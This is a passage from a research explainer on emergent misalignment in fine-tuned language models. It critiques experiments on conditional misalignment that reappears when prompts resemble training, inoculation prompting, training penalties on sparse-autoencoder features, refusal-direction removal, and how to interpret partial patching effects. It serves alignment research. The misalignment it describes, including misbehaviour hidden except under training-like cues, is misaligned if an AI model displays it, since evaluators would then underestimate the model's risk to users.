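This is good evidence that format affects how far the misalignment generalizes. Li and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that conversational data is closer to the test questions, which are also conversational. They also find that closeness in the original model's activations predicts which prompts will get harmful answers after fine-tuning. But their account of the insecure code is inconsistent. They say in the introduction that advice produces more misalignment than code, so turning insecure code into advice should have increased misalignment. In the caption to their results, however,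 they report that misalignment dropped both when code was turned into advice and when advice was turned into code. If so, closeness to the test questions can't be the whole explanation, and rewriting a dataset might weaken the misalignment regardless of format. Rewording the advice without changing its format would test this.

The conversion can also change more than the format. In Li and colleagues' example of insecure code, the original answer contains a flawed check on web addresses and doesn't mention the flaw. In the advice version, the assistant points out the flaw and says that fixing it is unnecessary. A model might generalize differently from hiding a problem than from openly dismissing it.

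As with patching, a loss of coherence could lower the misalignment score. A model trained to reply in code might give confused answers to ordinary questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that researchers who rely on a single misalignment rate can mistake a loss of capability for a change in behaviour.

An unplanned difference between datasets can produce a whole finding. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and then on safe answers to the same questions. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even when retrained on the risky advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. They used one base model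 and mainly one dataset, so length may matter less elsewhere, but it is easy to check.

### Misbehaviour that returns when the context resembles training

A model can have a low rate of misalignment on one set of prompts and a high rate on another. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows this for three methods of preventing emergent misalignment. The first mixes harmless examples into the harmful training data, and the second fine-tunes the model on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds to every training example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then leaves the instruction out at test time.

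All three methods looked successful on the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions in a context that resembled the training data, for example with the answer laid out like a coding task.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
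| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The mixing results are striking because GPT-4o's misalignment on ordinary prompts stayed below 0.4 percent even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. The result for later harmless training is much weaker. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41 percent is about ten of 2,400 answers. Harmless training seems to have removed nearly all the misalignment detectable with this prompt.

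The last row changes how to read Betley and colleagues' control for apparent intent. They found no broad misalignment in models trained on the control data, and suggested that a legitimate request gives the model an innocent explanation for the code. In the newer result, GPT-4.1 did learn some broad misalignment from this data but displayed it mainly in contexts like those in training. So the legitimate request affected where the misalignment appeared, and may have had less effect on whether the model learned it. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time in the same test, so the original interpretation may still be right for that model.

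A prompt might also provoke bad answers from any model, whatever its training. To rule this out, researchers can subtract the effect of the same cue on a control model. If *r*ₕ is the rate for the model trained on harmful data, *r*ₖ the rate for the control, and *c* the prompt with the cue added, the quantity of interest is

[*r*ₕ(*c*) − *r*ₕ(*x*)] − [*r*ₖ(*c*) − *r*ₖ(*x*)].

To control for the teaching data, Dubiński and colleagues used models fine-tuned on secure code. These models had near-zero misalignment with and without the cue, so nearly all of the 7.1 points come from the combination of cue and harmful training. In their inoculation experiments, some harmless system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), such as requests for honesty, brought back misalignment in GPT-4.1. They did not do so in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

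Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates two tendencies, a general one and one tied to features of the training prompts, and that the three methods mostly reduce the general one. Their results are also consistent with a single tendency that weakens gradually as prompts become less like the training data. Testing prompts at many degrees of similarity could help distinguish these explanations, since a single tendency should fade smoothly.

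Prompts can be similar in the activations they produce even if their wording differs. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried a range of system prompts on inoculated Qwen2.5 models. In the smaller model, the amount of misalignment a prompt brought back had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely its activations matched those from training, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. Kwon and colleagues note that the correlation with activations doesn't show that the measured activations cause the misalignment to return.

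### When every training example shares a pattern

Inoculation prompting adds a sentence with a particular meaning to the training data, which also makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this difference accounts for part of the method's success. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model may learn to behave badly mainly when that sentence is present, which they call conditionalization. Any constant pattern can cause it, including one with no connection to the behaviour.

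The experiments used seven set-ups from two earlier papers. In one version, every training example included an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another had the same effect. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings eliminated the reduction.

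These results are a serious problem for any study that removes a constant pattern between training and testing, but they don't show how much of the effect is due to conditionalization. Rewording the prompt may also weaken whatever its meaning contributes. Riché and Warncke trained only one model per condition. In a set-up where models learned to write in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts made both habits generalize more widely. They conclude that when inoculation works well, its effect is mostly not due to conditionalization.

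Experiments with placebo prompts support that conclusion. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not, although it was just as constant during training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that relevant prompts reduced misalignment more than placebos did, and that some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. Conditionalization alone would predict no protection there, since the training and test prompts match.

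The same confound could affect Li and colleagues' comparison of advice and code. Every example in a code dataset is formatted as code, so a model trained on it may have learned to misbehave mainly when a prompt looks like code. Their test questions were conversational, so they would have missed this. Researchers could check this by asking each model the same questions in both formats. If the code-trained model is as misaligned on code prompts as the advice-trained model is on conversational ones, the format affects where the misalignment appears. If it is less misaligned in both formats, the format also affects how much misalignment the model learns.

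### How much would any edit have changed?

Even a meaningless edit can change a model's answers. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight questions, in 200 ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version from four misaligned models. Another model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average spread in scores between versions of the same question ranged from 51.5 to 74.1 points across the four misaligned models. Li and colleagues also tested 100 paraphrases, which could affect harmfulness too.

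Li and colleagues don't define "spread". If it is the gap between the highest and lowest average, chance could account for much of it. Suppose half the answers to a question score 0 and half score 100. An average of 30 answers then has a standard error of about 9 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages will typically be about 50 points apart. Some of the variation is probably real, because a direction in the original model's activations partly predicts it. Computing 200 averages for the unchanged question, with the same number of answers in each, would show how much variation chance produces. Either way, a researcher who sees harmfulness fall by 20 points after one edit learns very little about why it fell.

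*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing every targeted edit with a harmless edit of the same size. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions led the language model DeepSeek-R1 to change 14.9 percent of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead led it to change 14.1 percent, so the first result alone does not show gender bias. The edits should match in size because larger paraphrases have larger effects. For one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens reversed 6 percent of a model's answers, and those that changed 60 percent reversed 14 percent.

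They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical recommendations, comparing each targeted edit with paraphrases matched for size. The difference was significant in only 5 of 120 tests. Under a much less strict comparison, with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

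A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried it on an edit that should change the answer. They changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller of their two models changed its answer 87 percent of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect the answer, made almost no difference. But a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too demanding, and the repeated study had only 100 cases. Its null results therefore don't show that gender has no effect.

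Making the edit in both directions can help distinguish a small effect from general sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse", and changing a woman to a man raised it. If the model were only reacting randomly to wording, the scores would move both ways within each type of swap, and the changes would largely cancel out.

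### Separating two explanations of the same drop

Even in a controlled comparison, a drop in misalignment can have several explanations. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on harmful gardening tips, and every user in the training data begins with "I'm new to gardening." When a user then says "I'm new to investing. Where should I put my savings?", the model gives harmful answers 40 percent of the time. Without the opening sentence, the rate is 5 percent. The model may have learned to give harmful advice to people who seem inexperienced, or to give it after the words "I'm new to". Both explain the drop but make different predictions for other openings.

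| Opening sentence | If inexperience matters | If the words matter |
|---|---|---|
| I'm new to investing. | 40% | 40% |
| (none) | 5% | 5% |
| I've never invested before. | 40% | 5% |
| I'm new to this bank, but I've invested for years. | 5% | 40% |
| I live close to the station. | 5% | 5% |

The third and fourth openings separate the explanations because one keeps only the meaning and the other keeps only the words. The last opening is a matched control. If the model also gives harmful answers 40 percent of the time with this opening, any opening sentence has the same effect, and both explanations are wrong. Each row needs several wordings, since a single sentence may have an effect of its own.

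Real models don't always fit either column. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' inoculation experiments, instructions with the opposite meaning to the training prompt could also bring back the unwanted behaviour, which suggests that shared words or sentence structure matter more than meaning. The effect varied greatly between training runs. With one prompt, some models never showed the behaviour and others showed it 90 percent of the time. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the cue and found that models often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt was negated. The paper concludes that the model responds to the token more than to its meaning. But replacing the token with ordinary synonyms often had the same effect, which points towards meaning. Wording and meaning probably both contribute, to a degree that differs between runs.

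Adding the feature to prompts that lack it is also useful, because it tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. As with patching, removing the feature and adding it can support different conclusions. For example, adding the opening about inexperience might produce harmful advice on money but not on cooking, in which case the behaviour needs both the cue and a suitable topic.

Once researchers have two prompts that differ only in the feature that matters, they can use activation patching to look for the parts of the model that respond to it. In the invented example, they could patch between the fine-tuned model's runs on "I've never invested before" and "I've often invested before". If patching a head transfers the harmful behaviour, that head carries information about the user's experience, or something that depends on it. Running the same prompts through the original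 model would show whether the head already carried this information before fine-tuning.

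## What does it show if a targeted training penalty prevents the behaviour?

Patching can't settle whether training needed a particular mechanism, so researchers also retrain the model with that mechanism restrained. One method is targeted regularization, which adds a penalty on the suspected mechanism to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty.

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The penalty measures how far the suspected mechanism has changed from its state in the original model, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, training increasingly favours solutions that fit the examples without changing the mechanism.

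Suppose a model becomes misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning with the penalty on the same data for the same number of steps. Then something the penalty prevented must have contributed to the misalignment. This is direct evidence for a training claim, though only for that model, dataset and length of training. The result is most interesting if the penalty blocked the way training would otherwise have produced the misalignment. But the penalty may instead have slowed learning in general, so that the model learned less of everything in the data.

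### Misalignment can fall because the model learned less

Lowering the learning rate can greatly reduce misalignment with little loss of performance on the training task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. In the seven open-model runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment had already acquired 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill on average. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't access checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

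These experiments did not target any mechanism, so a penalty that only slowed training could produce the same pattern. The checkpoint result may look slightly better than it is, because a test can miss a small amount of misalignment, but the GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem.

Training on bad medical advice gave a different result from training on insecure code. All 12 models became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10 percent of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between medical advice and their test prompts, many of which concern harm and safety. So if a penalty removes misalignment and the model still learns to give bad medical advice, slower learning is a less likely explanation than it would be for insecure code.

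### Penalizing 20 features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a targeted penalty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. At layer 20 of 32, they used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features responsible for the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a non-negative activation *z*. Their autoencoder had about 131,000 features.

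To narrow these down, they ran the original model and a misaligned one on 44 questions. They kept the 250 features whose average activation rose most from the original model to the misaligned one, and the 250 whose average activation fell most. They then steered both models with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every position, pushing the original model towards misalignment and the misaligned model away from it. They kept up to 80 features with the largest effects. For each of these, they found the strongest steering that made no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. The final 20 features could all induce some misalignment at that strength, and were the best at reducing it in the misaligned model.

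This search provides run-time evidence, much like inducing and restoring patches. To test the training claim, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on the 20 features. At each token of a training answer, they compared a feature's activation *z* with its activation *z*₀ in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty for each feature is

max(0, *z* − *z*₀)² if misalignment had raised the feature, and

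max(0, *z*₀ − *z*)² if misalignment had lowered it.

The penalty is one-sided. If a feature of the first kind has an original activation of 0.2, raising it to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.09, but lowering it to 0.1 adds none.

They tested the models on 29 questions that they had not used to choose the features. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 40 percent. With λ = 1,000, the rate was 21 percent. With λ = 100,000, it was 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Their judges could not label an incoherent answer as misaligned, so some of the improvement might not be real. But even if every incoherent answer would otherwise have been misaligned, this would explain only about a third of the fall. When they also froze layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't affect directly, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent and incoherence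 was close to its level under ordinary fine-tuning.

The models still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment with other training data. Averaged over six domains, a penalty with λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 percent, while bad advice in the trained domain fell by only about 4 percent and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points.

This is decent evidence that the penalty did more than slow learning, since Schreiber and Goldstein could not separate bad medical advice from misalignment by stopping training early. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with four others, but not with early stopping or a lower learning rate. Either comparison would have been a more direct test, because the bad advice and the misalignment might be easier to separate in a different model.

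### Random features and a general penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also penalized 20 features chosen at random, which did not reduce misalignment. This is a weak control because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so fine-tuning on financial advice would hardly change a random 20. The penalty would therefore stay near zero and have little effect on training.

A better control was to penalize the 20 features that had shifted most between the original and misaligned models, chosen without any steering tests. On the 44 selection questions, fine-tuning had shifted these features at least as much as those in the main experiment. Penalizing them reduced misalignment somewhat, but much less than penalizing the main experiment's features did. The penalty's effect therefore depends on which of the shifted features it covers.

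In another test, they kept the selected features but shuffled which ones the penalty stopped from rising and which from falling. This made the penalty less effective, and they conclude that the direction of movement matters. But shuffling also switches off part of the penalty, because a feature that fine-tuning raises can rise freely if the penalty applies only when it falls. One would therefore expect the shuffled penalty to have a weaker effect.

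A general penalty on divergence from the original model helps to test the "learned less" explanation because it restrains training without targeting any mechanism. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. If the original model gives token *i* probability *q*ᵢ and the fine-tuned model gives it *p*ᵢ, one form of the divergence is Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which is zero when the models agree exactly. (Weight decay is also a general penalty, but it doesn't tie the outputs to the original model's.)

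For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty interfered more with learning the bad advice than the penalty on the 20 features did. If the targeted penalty worked only by keeping the model close to the original, the two penalties should have performed about equally.

However, a KL penalty can tightly restrict what a model learns. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the training examples, where it directly opposes learning to give different answers. When they tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B a version of algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30 and 38 percent, depending on the difficulty, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0 or 1 percent. A targeted penalty could therefore do better than KL because it leaves the model's answers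 freer to change, even if the choice of target doesn't matter. Penalties on other internal features would be a fairer comparison.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu obtained these results with one pass through the training data. When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, it reached about 32 percent after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so training had not pushed the 20 features back up on the training examples.

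They considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer covered the original mechanism. The model might have learned to use other directions at layer 20 or earlier that have the same effect. Or the later layers, which the penalty doesn't restrain, might have learned to produce misaligned answers by themselves.

To test the role of the later layers, they repeated the longer training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers weren't necessary for it. They also took a model that had become misaligned again and replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token. This activation patching reduced misaligned answers to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 percent refusals. The changed later layers therefore could not produce the misalignment without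 a contribution from layer 20 or below.

This patch replaced the whole residual stream, so it can't distinguish new directions from old features whose meaning had changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu argue against a change of meaning by pointing out that the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately. That is fairly weak evidence, because a feature's effect on later layers could change without making the activations harder to reconstruct.

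The evidence for new directions is stronger. They repeated their search on the newly misaligned model and found another 20 features that could steer it. Each feature's score was the misalignment it could induce in the original model plus the misalignment it could remove from the misaligned one. The new features averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the first set. They then penalized a combined set of 100 features from both searches, and misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. Some of that improvement may come from penalizing five times as many features. Penalizing 100 features from the first search alone would show how much the new ones contributed.

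Another possibility is that the original 20 features became active again on the test questions. The penalty was computed only on the training examples, so a value near zero doesn't show that the features stayed inactive on other prompts. If they didn't, the old mechanism would have survived in contexts the penalty didn't cover, the reverse of conditional misalignment. Measuring the 20 features on the test questions would show whether this happened.

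These results rule out the claim that misalignment can develop only by changing the 20 features on the training examples. They are still consistent with the narrower claim that, during the first pass through the data, fine-tuning produces most of the misalignment by changing these features or something closely tied to them. Changing the features may be part of the easiest route to misalignment, which training takes first if nothing prevents it.

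Behaviour also returned by another route when Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed a refusal direction from models' weights and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. If *d* is the direction, with length 1, and *W* is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*.

In three Llama models, deleting the component cut refusals of harmful requests from at least 96 percent to between 1 and 8 percent. After fine-tuning, the models refused 45 to 63 percent of these requests, even though only about 0.1 percent of the training answers were refusals. Yet across all the experiments, fine-tuning restored at most 0.79 percent of the deleted component, so the models had learned to refuse again almost entirely without it.

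Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem with a training penalty in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on harmless reasoning problems, which made the models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. They penalized movement along a direction that separates refusal from compliance, but only in the layers where that direction seemed most relevant. When this wasn't enough, compensating movement appeared in the unpenalized layers, and they had to extend the penalty.

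### Leaving selected tokens out of the loss

Researchers can also restrain training by removing part of the training signal, which requires a hypothesis about the data but not about the model's internals. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) applied this to 6,849 examples of bad medical advice. They scored each token in the answers by how much more probable it was under a misaligned model than under the original model. Other researchers had trained the misaligned model on this kind of advice. Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned new, smaller models with the highest-scoring 40 percent of tokens left out of the loss. Those tokens stayed in the text, so the new models could still read them but were not trained to predict them.

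| Misaligned answers | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the loss | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% left out | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% left out | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random mask shows that losing 40 percent of the tokens isn't enough to prevent misalignment. But it matches the targeted mask only in the number of tokens removed, not in their share of the loss. A token given a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 contributes about 4.6. In Llama, a token's score had a correlation of 0.68 with its improbability under the original model, so the targeted mask removed a disproportionate share of the training signal. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and suggest a control mask matched for improbability.

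The masked Llama model also learned less from the data. On 200 held-out bad answers, its perplexity was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On medical vocabulary, perplexity was only slightly higher with the targeted mask than with the random one (5.4 compared with 4.2), but it was much higher on words that express assurance or generality, such as "completely" and "safe" (29.4 compared with 8.0). Masud and Parvez take this as a sign that the targeted mask mostly spared the medical content and removed an overconfident way of expressing it.

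The trouble with this interpretation is that the overconfident words are often what make the advice wrong. "It is safe to skip the second dose" is bad advice because of "safe" and "skip", and both are on Masud and Parvez's list of assurance words. With those words masked, a model could learn to predict the names of drugs and symptoms without learning to give bad advice about them. Masud and Parvez measured perplexity on bad answers but not how often the masked model gave bad medical advice. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the mask stopped misalignment from spreading or stopped the model from learning the bad advice. They also trained only one model per condition.

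### Removing or adding a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the suspected directions from the activations throughout training, instead of penalizing movement along them. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the method replaces each activation *h* with *h* − *VV*ᵀ*h*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports using this method on persona directions extracted from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, and removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the ablation may have prevented misalignment only by preventing that learning.

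Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and stops adding it afterward. This is meant to reduce how much training changes the weights to produce the direction, since it is already present. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with an "evil" direction in Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage in the training domain, where the data teaches misaligned answers.

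| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.1 / 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 0.2 / 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.8 / 6.2 |

Both methods prevented most of the general misalignment, but they usually reduced the intended behaviour too. Only steering with insecure code left that behaviour intact, so the other results could partly reflect weaker learning. Each figure comes from a single training run.

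An intervention that clearly changes the outcome of training may not work through the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a "hallucination" direction while fine-tuning models on data that encouraged them to make things up. Without steering, 61 percent of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got it to comply with a harmful request. At the highest steering strength, only 22 percent did, but the model still scored 94.6 percent for hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, but the hallucination score was still 77.3 percent.

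With the penalty, the models became much better at refusing but continued to hallucinate. A researcher who measured only harmful compliance might miss this and conclude that fine-tuning had weakened refusal by making the models hallucinate. The direction probably overlaps with something that affects refusal, as Tang and colleagues suggest. So it is important to check that a penalty changes the suspected mechanism at least as much as one would expect from its effect on behaviour.

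### Making the test more informative

Researchers should compare penalized and unpenalized models that have learned the intended task equally well. They can match the two by stopping the unpenalized model's fine-tuning early or lowering its learning rate. If the penalized model is still less misaligned, slower learning can't be the whole explanation. The task measure should include the behaviour the data teaches, such as how often the model gives bad advice on new medical questions. Training loss and perplexity aren't enough, because they average over many words that have little to do with whether the advice is bad.

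A matched control penalizes features that are thought to be irrelevant but that fine-tuning normally moves about as much as the suspected ones. The two penalties should also raise the task loss by similar amounts. Ideally, researchers would repeat this with several sets of control features to show how much the results vary by chance. In an experiment that masks tokens, the control tokens should account for the same share of the loss as the suspected tokens.

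Testing a range of penalty strengths also helps, because it gives a dose-response curve. If the hypothesis is right, misalignment should fall as the penalty reduces activity in the suspected mechanism, before learning of the task suffers much. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results broadly fit this pattern. Masud and Parvez tested only a 40 percent mask, so their results don't show whether a much smaller one would prevent misalignment and leave more of the medical advice intact.

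Finally, researchers should continue training well past the point where the unpenalized model becomes misaligned, and measure the suspected mechanism on both training and test prompts. If misalignment returns and the mechanism is active again on the test prompts, the penalty may only have delayed or hidden the mechanism. If misalignment returns while the mechanism stays inactive on both sets of prompts, a different mechanism is producing it. If misalignment doesn't return, that is better evidence that training produces the behaviour only through this mechanism, though a still longer run could change the result.

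## How should a partial effect be read?

Few interventions remove a behaviour completely. Replacing five heads, for example, removed about three quarters of the misalignment in two of Haseeb and Tahir's models. Researchers often summarize such a result as a recovery fraction, the share of the difference between two models that an intervention undoes. If *Y* measures the behaviour, then for a restoring patch

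recovery fraction = (*Y* fine-tuned − *Y* patched) / (*Y* fine-tuned − *Y* original).

Suppose the original model misbehaves in 2 percent of its answers, the fine-tuned model in 42 percent and the patched model in 14 percent. The patch has removed 28 of the 40 points that fine-tuning added, so the recovery fraction is 70 percent. This fraction also depends on how the patched part combines with the rest of the model, so it doesn't show that the part is 70 percent of the mechanism.

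### How two parts can combine

Suppose fine-tuning changed only two parts of a model, A and B, which play equal roles. The table gives the rate of misbehaviour with neither, one or both changes in place, and what a researcher would find by patching A.

| How A and B combine | Neither | One | Both | Share removed by restoring A | Share produced by adding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
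| Both are needed | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| They add on the log-odds scale | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 79% | 21% |

If either of two changes is enough to produce the full effect, removing them one at a time leaves the effect intact, so a researcher who tests them this way will find no mechanism. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the two shares removed sum to 200 percent.

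In the last row, each change adds 2 to the log-odds of misbehaviour, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate of misbehaviour. The log-odds rise from −4 to −2 with one change and to 0 with both, so each change supplies half of the total on this scale. But the rate itself rises by only 10 points in the first step and by 38 in the second. Adding A to the original model produces the smaller rise, and removing A from the model with both changes undoes the larger one, so A appears to account for either 21 or 79 percent of the effect, depending on the test.

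*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference between the two directions to classify connections inside a model. If only removal has an effect, both parts are needed. If only addition has an effect, either part is enough. If both have an effect, the contributions add. This works well when every patch has a large effect or none. But with a cut-off of 25 percent, the log-odds example would count as needing both parts.

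### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis describes these cases more exactly. It divides the effect of a cause into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace the idea to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024). In a study of fine-tuning, the cause is the change in the weights and the mediator might be the output of part A. The direct effect is then whatever the fine-tuning does through part B.

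Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching measure different quantities. They compare runs on two prompts, but the algebra is the same for two models. Let *Y*(1, 0) be the behaviour with A changed and B not, and so on. The total effect is the sum of

- the pure indirect effect, *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)
- the pure direct effect, *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)
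- the interaction, *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 1) + *Y*(0, 0).

An inducing patch on A measures only the pure indirect effect, while a restoring patch also includes the interaction. In the log-odds example, the total of 48.2 points consists of 10.1 through A, 10.1 through B and 28.0 of interaction. Those 28 points appear only when both changes are made, so no experiment can assign them to one part. The interaction is negative when either part alone is enough to produce the effect, and positive when both are needed.

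Interactions can be very large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, and took their altered activations from prompts in which no name is repeated. Inserting one Name Mover head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing that output from a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. By contrast, the heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when added alone, because other heads have to use their output, but removing them lowered the logit difference substantially.

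A group of heads can appear to account for more than 100 percent of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the known circuit, replacing their outputs with those from an altered prompt, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads the same way lowered it by only 3.68, so the circuit's share of the effect is 129 percent. This happens because the other 118 heads push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

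The interaction is zero if the output responds linearly to the changes, and it tends to be small if the changes are small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings of heads from the two directions correlated at 0.92. With the more different prompts the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A rate of misaligned answers is far from linear, because it depends on probabilities and on a judge's cut-off. Researchers who report only a rate should therefore expect some interaction even if the parts contribute independently inside the model.

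### Shapley values

One popular way to make the shares sum to 100 percent comes from game theory. Imagine adding the changed parts to the original model one at a time and recording how much the behaviour increases with each. A part's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. With two parts, A's value is

½ [*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)] + ½ [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)],

which is the average of what adding A produces and what removing A undoes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses this method to divide an attention head's importance among its three inputs (queries, keys and values), and the three shares sum to the head's total.

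Shapley values always add up to 100 percent of the effect, rather than totals such as 0 or 200, and they don't depend on which part the researcher tests first. But in all three rows of the table above, they give A and B half each. A researcher who saw only those values couldn't tell whether restoring A would remove all the misbehaviour or none of it.

Shapley values also depend on the scale used to measure the output. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies them to models that answer questions about images, makes this choice explicit by defining the values with a function that converts the model's raw output into the quantity to be shared. Suppose A adds 4 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, B adds 1, and the original value is −4.5. On the log-odds scale, A gets 80 percent of the credit. If the output is instead measured by whether the answer is harmful, and the model always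 gives its more probable answer, A and B get 50 percent each, because both changes are needed to raise the log-odds above zero.

A part's share of the credit also depends on how the researcher groups the parts. If three heads can each produce the behaviour alone, each gets a third of the credit. If the researcher treats two of them as a single unit, the remaining head's share rises to a half, even though the model is unchanged. Calculating exact shares requires a run for every combination of parts, which is impossible for hundreds of heads, so researchers estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

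### Later parts can compensate

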